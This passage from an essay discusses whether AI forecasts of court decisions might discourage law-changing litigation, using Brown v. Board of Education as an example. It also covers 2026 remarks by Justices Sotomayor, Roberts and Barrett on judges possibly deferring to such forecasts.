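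Stiglitz gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. Thurgood Marshall, who led the litigation, doubted that a majority of the justices would overrule *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 case that had allowed "separate but equal" facilities. The Court had declined to reconsider *Plessy* in 1950. A model trained on that record would probably have predicted that Marshall would lose.

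Always predicting reversal would have got *Brown* right, because the lower court in Kansas had ruled for the school board. But the lawyers' important choice came earlier, when they decided to attack segregation itself instead of asking for equal schools within it. A model might well have given the narrower claim better odds, reasonably, since it was the safer way to win, but following that forecast could have left *Plessy* standing for longer.

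Marshall went ahead despite his doubts, so it is unclear how many such cases a forecast would stop. Organisations that litigate for a cause often accept long odds, and a model that gave a supposedly hopeless claim a 25% chance might encourage them. The Supreme Court also turns away nearly all petitions, so it would not run out of cases. The lost cases would mainly be in the lower courts, where a client with an ordinary commercial dispute has no reason to pay for a change in the law that will benefit other people. Stiglitz cites research showing that state courts now decide fewer cases about electronic consumer contracts, leaving that area of law less developed. This is evidence that the law suffers when fewer cases are decided, but it doesn't show that forecasts reduce the number of cases.

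Justice Sotomayor, one of two justices who raised concerns in 2026, told law students in Alabama that the justices are too predictable. Gulati found the same consistency reassuring, and accuracy figures can't show which of them is right. But Sotomayor also told the students not to graduate without mastering AI as a tool, according to the Washington Examiner.

Roberts was more concerned about how forecasts might affect judges than about lawyers' use of AI. At Rice University on March 17, he said that AI makes mistakes "but so do young lawyers", according to Rice University's *Inside the court*. He also suggested that judges would need "a great deal of courage" to disagree with it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts* (2026) reports. Stiglitz reads this as a warning that judges may hesitate to rule against a confident forecast.

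If judges deferred to a model's forecasts, they would make those forecasts come true. The model's published record would improve even if the model had not, and later judges would find it harder to disagree with it. Justice Barrett said in May 2026 that the Court does not use AI because it would be insecure, so the justices are presumably not consulting these systems in chambers. They can still read public forecasts such as The Economist's while a case is pending, and researchers who later score those forecasts cannot tell whether one predicted a vote or influenced it.
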